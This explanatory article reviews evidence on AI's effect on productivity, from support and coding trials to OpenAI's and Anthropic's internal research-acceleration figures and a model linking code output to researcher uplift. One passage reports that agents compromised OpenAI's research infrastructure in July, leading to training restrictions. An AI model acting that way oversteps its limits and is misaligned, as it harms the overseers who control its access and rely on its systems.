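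Workers with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. They finished each chat sooner, handled more chats at once and resolved a slightly larger share of them. The higher resolution rate is evidence that they did not become faster by giving worse answers.

The gain depended heavily on who used the assistant. Less skilled and less experienced workers resolved 30 percent more issues per hour, while the most skilled gained little speed and their quality fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience and no assistant. A company with mostly experienced staff could therefore see a much smaller gain from the same system. The weakest workers also seem to rely on AI most. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, the lowest-performing fifth of workers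 followed the AI's suggestions 39 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the top fifth.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the assistant had outages, workers remained more productive than they had been before they first used it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. They had apparently learned from it, so comparing outages with normal days would understate what the company gained by adopting AI. The same comparison could overstate the gain in a job where people have come to depend on AI.

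### From code to finished software

Unlike a support worker who resolves an issue, a developer who writes code has not finished the job, because somebody must still review and release it. Chen and Stratton followed this whole process at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Their data, from Jellyfish, cover about 300 million code changes, task updates, calendar entries and other work events by some 700,000 workers.

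They compared firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all, and estimated the effects of agents separately from those of assistants, which suggest code as a developer works. They measured finished software by counting the issues and epics that firms resolved in Jira, a program for tracking work. An issue is a piece of work such as a bug fix, which counts as resolved once the code is in use, and an epic is a whole project or feature.

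| Outcome | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30%* |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | +9%* | +20%* |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23%* |
| Finished issues and projects | Small increase | Small increase, at most 12% |
| All employees | No clear change | No clear change, a fall of at most 2.9% |
| Engineers | No clear change | No clear change, a fall of at most 13.8% |

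Asterisks mark statistically significant effects, meaning those too large to attribute to chance. The limits in the last column are the largest changes that the data do not rule out.

Agents clearly led to more code, but the increase in finished software was too small to distinguish from zero. A count of finished tasks would miss some of the gain if the tasks had become larger, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no change in the average predicted time.

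They attribute the lost gains from agents to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. This could cancel the gain completely. For example, a hypothetical team writes 100 changes a week and can review 110. With agents it writes 123, but it can still release at most 110. If each change also takes 10 percent more effort to review, the team can review only 100 and releases no more than before.

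Agents may still be useful to these firms. The data allow for an increase of up to 12 percent in finished software, which would be valuable. A firm could also benefit by making the same software with fewer engineers. If output rose by 12 percent and the number of engineers fell by 13.8 percent, the extremes of what the data allow, output per engineer would have risen by 30 percent. It is unlikely that both extremes are true, but the study provides much better evidence that the gains in code did not fully carry over to finished software than it does of how much carried over.

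*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found the same pattern with much larger numbers. It matched AI users with similar developers in a sample of more than 100,000 on GitHub. The cumulative increase in commits was 40 percent for tools that complete code, 140 percent once interactive agents were included and 180 percent with autonomous agents. But with all three included, the number of projects rose by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. The numbers are probably larger partly because Chen and Stratton measured everyone at a firm that had adopted AI, including people who seldom used it.

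Chen and Stratton's comparison could mislead if the firms that adopted AI earlier would have grown faster anyway. They argue that the timing depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took, which had little to do with a firm's growth. That is plausible, but a well-run firm may also finish these steps faster. In an earlier post, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, they reported that assistants sped up coding tasks more than tasks where AI could help little. Better management alone would probably have sped up both by similar amounts.

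Raymond and Dillon used contract review dates as a cleaner source of variation in when firms adopted Copilot. The firms in their study already had contracts with GitHub, and the review dates were fixed before Copilot existed. Buying Copilot was easier during a review because the lawyers and security staff were already meeting. A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review.

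Raymond and Dillon used this to study hiring, not output. Firms that had had their review made about 51 technical hires a quarter instead of 55. Since the review changed the decision of only some firms, the effect on those firms must have been larger, and the researchers estimate that their hiring fell by 29 percent, to about 39. The total number of technical staff did not change in the first year, which fits Chen and Stratton's results. The review dates had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot's launch or on the hiring of accountants afterwards, so ordinary budget cycles are an unlikely explanation. (Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

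### METR's trials with developers

The best-known randomised trial of AI in software found that AI slowed developers down. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.

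Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 2 to 39 percent, so the size of the slowdown was very uncertain. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted even larger savings, of 39 and 38 percent respectively.

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. But they couldn't tell how AI changed those times, because they never saw the same task done both with and without it. Executives who estimate AI's effect on a whole firm have the same problem.

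The trial also shows why fixing the outcome in advance matters. The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as one task. When they could use AI, they wrote 47 percent more lines of code for each hour they had expected the work to take. Counting lines would have shown a large gain from the same work.

The result is now out of date as a measure of AI. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on mature projects that they knew unusually well. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported in February that the second trial's results were unreliable.

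The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both results are compatible with no effect, but the estimates probably understate the true gain because of who took part and which tasks they chose.

Some developers refused to join METR's study because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

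For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. If AI cuts four of them to half an hour and doesn't speed up the other six, the total falls from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30 percent. But if the developer submits only those six to the trial, it will find no saving, even if the researchers properly randomize which tasks are done with AI.

One developer also completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, and could not say how long either had taken. METR proposed alternatives, including shorter trials with better pay, trials that assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, and trials in which everyone does the same task.

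METR has since published results from two other methods. In a May survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were slower with it. The two groups may have done different work, so this does not prove the respondents wrong. But METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

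The other method doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result covers a single task and measures the gain from using the newer model instead of the older one, not the total effect of AI.

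### What one company's records showed

Companies that have already introduced AI can still learn something from their own records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target in ten months, but estimates of how much of the increase was due to AI depend on the method used.

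| Comparison | Increase in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| April 2026 with early 2025 | 109% |
| Each developer before and after adopting AI | 42% |
| The same, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in a given month | 22% |
| Only with developers who had not yet adopted AI (two methods) | 14% and 18% |
| Adoption plus accumulated use, at the level of April 2026 | 46% |

The figure in the first row includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. The two estimates in the fourth row are not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. They are also probably too low, because they treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a general trend, although AI may have caused much of it. He and his colleagues prefer the last figure, which allows the gain to grow as developers use AI more. But part of that growth may reflect reverse causation, since developers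 who produce more code for any reason will also accumulate more AI-written lines.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The downside was in review, as it was at the firms in the Jellyfish data. Each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by any person fell from 89 to 68 percent as the company turned to automated review. The count of pull requests does not reflect this drop in human review.

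### Tests that a firm could run

A firm that has not yet given a tool to everyone can introduce it in stages, in random order. If 60 teams will all get a new agent within nine months, the firm can randomly pick 20 to start now, 20 in three months and 20 in six. Until the last group starts, it can compare the teams that have the agent with those still waiting. The order has to be random because otherwise eager teams will go first. At the company with the doubling target, early adopters produced far more pull requests than their colleagues even before they used AI.

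The firm should write down what it will count before the draw. For software, this could be the number of features customers are using after a month and the number of faults. The measure should come near the end of production, since a count of commits or pull requests would miss a bottleneck in review. The test also needs to last long enough to capture delayed gains. McElheran and colleagues found that manufacturers lost productivity before they gained it, so a three-month trial might capture only the loss.

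Many firms are too small to measure AI's effect on output precisely. Suppose the output of similar teams typically varies by 30 percent, and a firm gives AI to 20 of its 40 teams. The margin of error is then about 19 percentage points in either direction, and the firm would probably miss a real gain of 10 percent. To detect that gain four times out of five, it would need about 140 teams in each group. The firm can get a more precise estimate by measuring how much each team's output changes from its own earlier level. If those changes vary by only 10 percent, the margin with 40 teams falls to about 6 points.

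A very small firm can randomise tasks instead of people, as METR did. The analyst at the report firm could agree the topic and length of each report with the customer, then flip a coin to decide whether to use AI, and record how long the report takes. A few dozen reports might be enough to confirm a time saving as large as 40 percent. The test would not cover new products, such as the daily market update.

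If staff would refuse to work without AI, the firm can randomise an offer instead, such as training in a new agent. Suppose it offers the training to a random half of its staff. Later, 70 percent of that half use the agent, compared with 40 percent of the others, and average output is 6 percent higher in the half offered training. The offer led an extra 30 percent of that half to use the agent, so the effect on those people is about 6 / 0.3, or 20 percent. Raymond and Dillon used the same reasoning with contract reviews. The reasoning fails if the training also helps people who never use the agent.

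The firm can also give a new model to some randomly chosen staff a few weeks before the rest. This is cheap, and it shows whether the upgrade is worth its price, which is what a manager usually has to decide.

### Where the comparisons break down

These methods assume that AI affects only the people who have it, which is often false within a firm. Suppose two teams each finish 100 tasks a month. One gets AI and finishes 120, but the other has to review the extra code and finishes only 90. The comparison shows a gain of 30 tasks, but the firm gained only 10. The comparison can also hide a gain, for example if the team without AI uses tools that the other team built with it. Assigning AI to whole departments instead of individuals reduces the problem, but it leaves fewer groups to compare.

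Comparing separate firms avoids most of these spillovers but introduces another. If an adopter wins customers from the rival it is being compared with, the difference between the two firms includes the rival's loss as well as the adopter's gain, so it overstates AI's effect on the adopter.

The results also go out of date quickly. The support workers used GPT-3, and Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, before Claude Code had a version for large companies. A firm that ran a careful trial in 2025 cannot assume that its result holds for the agents it uses now. Raymond and Dillon note that suppliers sell upgrades through the same scheduled reviews, so researchers could repeat their method for each new generation of tools.

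The hardest problem is that fewer and fewer people work without AI. One attempt to test whether AI users gained more than non-users after each new model had only 36 developers still working without AI after the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Those who remain are also likely to be unusual in their work or their attitude to AI. Forcing others to stop using AI would not restore the old comparison, because they may be out of practice at working without it and their firm may have redesigned its work around it. Such a test would measure how well the firm copes with losing AI, not what it would have produced if it had never adopted it.

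Firms can still compare each new model with the last. In principle they could multiply the results, much as statisticians link yearly price indices, so that two successive 1.5-fold speed-ups would make a 2.25-fold speed-up. But each comparison would reflect the tasks and habits of its time, and errors would accumulate. The first comparison would also have to be against no AI at all, and a firm that did not make it before its staff came to depend on AI can no longer do so.

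## What have AI developers measured inside their own research teams?

Companies that develop AI have the same problem as other firms, because few of their researchers still work without AI. They are unusual in that their staff often get the strongest models before customers do, and they can log in detail what those models do. Their research also improves AI itself, so faster research can lead to a model that speeds up research again.

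In this section, output means research progress in improving AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published data on their own staff. Because research progress has no price or natural unit, they mostly count intermediate steps, such as code and experiments.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the median researcher in the company's research organisation used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that would come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively. The median OpenAI researcher would reach Uber's limit of $1,500 a month on the third day.

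These amounts use the prices outside customers pay, not OpenAI's cost of running the models. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

OpenAI also compared how long its agents ran with how long its staff worked. Before June, the agents' total was smaller. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per human workday and points out that many agents can run at the same time. The total includes subagents, which other agents launch to do part of a task. If a researcher starts one agent that launches five subagents, and all six run for half an hour, they add three agent-hours.

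An hour of an agent's running time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work, so the 3.1 days of agent time can't be counted as 3.1 out of every 4.1 days of work, or 76 percent of the research. A new model that did the same tasks twice as fast would halve the agent time.

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the number rose along with the use of Codex, its coding agent, but also that its computing power has grown significantly since 2025. If computing power per researcher doubled and experiments stayed the same size, researchers could run twice as many experiments without any help from AI.

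A count of experiments also doesn't show which models they were for. The record month for experiments was also one in which OpenAI limited work on Astra, one of its most advanced models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI restricted the systems it uses for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It added restrictions on Astra on 7 August. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the loss, apparently because researchers had switched to models they could still use.

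A drop in requests for help is some of the best evidence that AI has replaced human work. OpenAI's researchers now post less often in one of the main internal channels for getting technical support from other teams, and the company knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over those questions. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Answering these requests is only one kind of work, but colleagues used to do it and apparently no longer need to.

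OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Between January and July, success rates generally rose across the groups. But over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so many of these successes came from a researcher and an agent working together.

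OpenAI concluded from its measurements that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with its figures for code and experiments, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become bottlenecks. The data also cover most, but not all, use of coding agents.

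In November, OpenAI published a second account, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents now complete 46 percent of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they do so without human help, and that top researchers use as much as $23,000 of AI a day.

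Agents' success rates differ greatly by type of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). An overall rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks. If four fifths of a team's tasks were checks and the rest were inference coding, its agents would succeed 68 percent of the time. With the opposite mix, the same agents would succeed 36 percent of the time.

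### What researchers use agents for

OpenAI classified its agents' tokens using a list of tasks from Epoch AI to see which parts of research involve AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains why the US government's occupational database is too coarse for this. The closest occupation in the database has only 15 tasks, one of which is as broad as analysing problems and developing solutions involving computer hardware and software. Epoch AI's list has more than 60 tasks in six phases.

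| Phase | Work it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment and outside work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions |

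Epoch AI compiled the list from published research and brainstorming. It split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate the parts at very different times. The "run" phase, for example, has separate groups of tasks for monitoring training runs, maintaining large computing clusters and keeping models available to users.

Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and at 4 it does most of the task while a person supervises. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective.

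An average rating would hide bottlenecks. If every task had a rating of 4, people would supervise all of the research but do little of it themselves. If 80 percent of tasks had a rating of 5 and the rest had a rating of 0, the average would also be 4, but AI would be no help with a fifth of the tasks, and those might delay all the others.

Epoch AI points out that the list could become outdated. Some tasks could disappear without anyone automating them, because AI systems may not need to, for instance, write memos to each other. AI could also make progress in ways that don't resemble today's research, and a list of human tasks would not cover that progress.

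In January, OpenAI's agents produced most of their tokens while writing research and infrastructure code. By August, use had grown in every phase of research, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning still accounted for a very small fraction of tokens. This fits OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities, but tokens are a poor measure of planning. If an agent gave 200 words of advice on which project to pursue and then wrote 50,000 words of code, planning would account for 0.4 percent of its output, even if the researcher followed the advice completely.

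Token counts also leave out work that people do without agents, so OpenAI's data show how agents' output divides among the phases, but not what share of each phase AI performs.

### Anthropic's surveys

Anthropic (2025), in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they said they used Claude in 59 percent of their daily work and were 50 percent more productive because of it. They estimated that these figures had been 28 and 20 percent a year earlier. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work to Claude.

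About half of the respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* answered an open invitation on internal message channels. The others replied to direct messages, which had a response rate of 31 percent. The survey was not anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond and that staff may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. The questionnaire offered answers in bands, such as 20 to 40 percent more work in the same time, so the average of 50 percent is approximate.

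Usage logs support the direction of these answers. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude Code took in a session without human input rose from an average of 9.8 actions to 21.2. The average number of user messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Merged pull requests per engineer at Anthropic had also risen by 67 percent when its engineering teams adopted Claude Code.

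In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reports a much higher figure from a March survey of 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, as without access to any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases.

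The 2026 poll covered only the kinds of projects that people would have worked on anyway. This is an improvement on the 2025 survey, in which respondents said that 27 percent of their work with Claude would not have happened without it. A researcher answering the 2025 survey could have counted AI-made charts that nobody needed as productivity, but respondents to the 2026 poll should have left such work out.

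The change from 1.5 to 4 times in seven months is not a reliable trend. The first number is an average for engineers and researchers across the company, and the second is a median for research teams that answered a different question. METR (2026) reviewed another staff survey, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

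### Anthropic's records and tests

Anthropic also reports that its engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to, but it gives two different baselines. The introduction compares the average engineer's code per quarter with that from 2021 to 2025. A later passage compares the typical engineer's code per day in the second quarter of 2026 with that in 2024.

The baselines should give different results, because code per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to rise. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in each year up to 2024 and 200 in 2025. The five-year average is 120. If the engineer now merges 800, that is eight times the 2024 figure but 6.7 times the five-year average.

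Anthropic says the eightfold increase in output per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The timing of the increase is stronger evidence of AI's effect than its size, because output per engineer was constant for four years, rose when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster when Claude began to work alone for longer.

Anthropic measured task success by having Claude judge Claude Code sessions. A session counted as successful if the agent clearly completed the user's tasks without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic notes that changes in what people ask for can cause short-term swings in these rates.

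Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It then showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025. With 129 cases, chance alone could move the 64 percent by about eight points in either direction.

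These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the researcher's choice was easier to improve on. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If strong moments were nine times as common as weak ones, a model that did better than the researcher at 64 percent of weak moments and 20 percent of strong ones would do better in about 24 percent of all cases. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is good evidence that the models improved, but not that they now choose better than researchers do.

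Two other tests set a goal in advance. In one, Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Because the task stays the same, the comparison isn't affected by people giving different work to each new model. However, the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the speed-up in real training.

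In the other test, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic scored each solution by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97 percent. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, while two people working a 40-hour week would put in 80 hours. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

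### Comparing the two companies

The table groups the main figures from OpenAI's September account and Anthropic's June account by what they measure. A dash means the account has no comparable figure.

| Quantity | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI per researcher | More than $600 a day at the median | – |
| Agents' running time | 3.1 workdays per human workday | – |
| Code per person | Rising | 8 times as much |
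| Experiments per person | Highest since January 2025 | – |
| Success on delegated tasks | Rising, often with human intervention | 76% on open-ended tasks |
| Choice of research direction | Minimal share of agents' tokens | Better than the researcher in 64% of weak moments and about 20% of strong ones |
| Staff estimates of their own output | – | 4 times as much at the median |
| Share of research progress due to AI | – | – |

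Even figures in the same row are not always comparable. Anthropic's 76 percent and the 46 percent that OpenAI reported in November are both success rates. But Anthropic grouped tasks by how open-ended they were, and OpenAI grouped them by how long they would take a person, so the difference between the figures does not show that Anthropic's agents are better.

Google's figures are even harder to compare, because its 75 percent share of AI-written code covers the whole company, not just Google DeepMind, its AI research arm. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that most of DeepMind's staff might be using Anthropic's models under a deal for computing power. If that speculation is right, the strength of Google's own models would be a poor guide to how much AI speeds up its research. Meta's target for AI-written code concerns how its engineers work, not how fast its research advances.

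### AI judges and missing denominators

Both companies rely on AI to judge success because there are too many sessions for people to read. A judge that is too lenient will inflate the results. Suppose agents complete 60 of 100 tasks, and the judge recognises 57 of those successes but also passes 16 of the 40 failures. The measured success rate is then 73 percent instead of 60. If a new model is no better but its failures look more convincing, the judge might pass 24 of them, and the measured rate would rise to 81 percent.

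Anthropic's 127 strong moments are a useful check on its judge, since a judge that always favoured AI would have preferred the models in those moments too. The check does not rule out subtler errors, such as missing a fault that appears a week later and so is not in the transcript. The companies could measure these by having researchers grade a random sample of sessions some time after the work was finished.

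A success rate also depends on which tasks are counted. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 20 failed and 40 were uncertain, this method would give a rate of 67 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent.

The tasks that researchers never give to agents are also missing. Suppose a team has 100 tasks a week that would each take a person two to four hours, and it delegates half of them to agents. If the agents complete 46 percent of the delegated tasks, they complete 23 percent of the total. To calculate AI's share of the work, a company would have to log what people do without AI as carefully as it logs what agents do.

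Anthropic estimates that automated code review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Its evidence does not include how many harmless changes Claude would have flagged, which readers would also need to know to judge whether the review saves time.

The companies choose which figures to publish, and they sell the tools in question. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay about its business, uses 3.1 agent-workdays to illustrate how customers can benefit from more capable models. In a July note on measuring AI research ability, METR (2026) warns that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased towards successes. Both companies did publish some unflattering results, such as the frequent interventions at OpenAI and the 20 percent at Anthropic. A fixed set of measures, chosen in advance and published every quarter, would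 still be more convincing, because a company could not quietly drop one that stopped improving.

### How much of the progress is due to AI?

Neither company's account gives the share of research progress that is due to AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, comes closer, because one of its three measures is the share of AI research and development work that AI performs. But as with the analyst's reports, AI could perform most of the work and account for much less of the output.

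Estimating AI's share of progress requires a way to measure progress. One candidate is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model can predict text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI published its loss curve in November, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's. Loss is a result of research rather than a step towards it, but it leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. It also falls for many reasons, including larger training runs. METR's July note points out that estimating AI's contribution to such progress also requires estimating the contributions of human researchers and computing power.

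METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

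METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the figure was 1.4. One possible reason is that the index had understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models.

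METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, which is a smaller share of total progress. If Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two, AI accounts for 0.8 of the additional unit, or 40 percent of the current total. AI's share would be 18 percent if the current rate were 1.3 units a year, and 53 percent if it were 3. These figures leave out the help that researchers already had from AI in 2024 and 2025, so AI's full share would be somewhat higher.

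Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how much can depend on what a company leaves out. Anthropic's public risk report, published in August, described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached twofold. In the private report, which METR read, the central estimate was just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above twofold plausible.

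## How much faster does research go when code output multiplies?

Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as they used to, but research progress may have grown by less because code is only part of research. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the effect on research as *researcher uplift*, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output when computing power stays the same. An uplift of 2 is equivalent to every researcher doing everything twice as fast. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had probably given Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2, with about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

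This is one researcher's opinion. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with it, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's developer trials, found a twofold uplift plausible but thought Kwa had concluded too much from a single metric.

### From code output to researcher uplift

Kwa assumes that researchers spent half of their working time on code before AI, which was roughly the median answer when Kwa asked people what seemed reasonable. The other half went on everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. The simplest model combines the two in a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in which each input has a fixed exponent:

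research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5.

Both inputs equal 1 before AI. If code rises to 8 and other work stays at 1, research output rises to √8, or 2.83, because each of the three doublings of code adds 41 percent. In general, if code output rises by a factor *M* and coding took up a share β of working time before AI, the uplift *U* in research output is *M*^β.

The Cobb-Douglas formula fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at one. To allow other values, Kwa uses a formula with an adjustable elasticity σ. Let *g* be the factor by which AI raises the amount of code a researcher produces per hour. If researchers divide their time in the way that yields the most research, then

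*U* = (β × *g*^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ − 1)) and *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ − 1).

Outsiders don't know *g*, but they know that *M* is about 8, so the two equations give both *g* and *U* for any chosen σ.

Suppose a researcher with a 40-hour week used to spend 20 hours on code and now produces eight times as much code. With an elasticity of 0.5, other work becomes the bottleneck, so the researcher cuts coding to about 7 hours, leaving 33 for the rest. This requires coding 23 times as fast. With an elasticity of 2, code can replace much of the other work, so the researcher codes for 33 hours and needs to be only 4.8 times as fast. Despite this difference, the uplift is similar, at 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second.

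| Elasticity (σ) | Time spent on code with AI | Coding speed per hour (*g*) | Researcher uplift (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5% | About 114× | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 23.3× | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 32% | 12.5× | 2.80 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 8.0× | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | 70% | 5.7× | 2.86 |
| 2.0 | 83% | 4.8× | 2.91 |
| 3.0 | 95% | 4.2× | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel, as METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* explains. With a lower elasticity, researchers must be coding faster to account for the eightfold output, which pushes the estimate up. But extra code is also worth less when other work doesn't keep pace, which pushes it down. For elasticities near one,

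change in ln *U* ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (σ − 1).

The term in square brackets is zero when ln *M* is 2, which makes *M* about 7.39. At 8 it is only 0.08.

Anthropic's figure is so close to 7.39 by coincidence. The calculation will become less precise if code output keeps growing. If *M* were 20, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4 with an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0 with an elasticity of 2.

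### Why output is more useful than speed

Kwa argues that total code output is a better guide to uplift than how much faster researchers code, which a company might prefer to measure, for example with a timed trial. Suppose a trial found that AI made coding eight times as fast. The uplift would be 1.78 if code and other work must be used in fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law, 2.83 if the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, and 4.5 if it is 2. The trial would therefore leave a wide range of possible uplifts.

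Total output narrows the range because it also reflects how researchers responded. If they needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they would have spent most of the time they saved on other work, and code output would have risen to only 1.78 times its earlier level. Even infinitely fast coding could at most have doubled code output, because other work would then take up the whole week instead of half of it. An eightfold increase therefore rules out fixed proportions. Kwa also considers elasticities below 0.5 implausible, because they would require coding to be more than 23 times as fast and take up less than 17 percent of researchers' time.

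All of this depends on researchers dividing their time well. A sceptic who is confident that code cannot replace much other work could conclude from the same eightfold increase that researchers are writing too much code.

### Relaxing the assumptions

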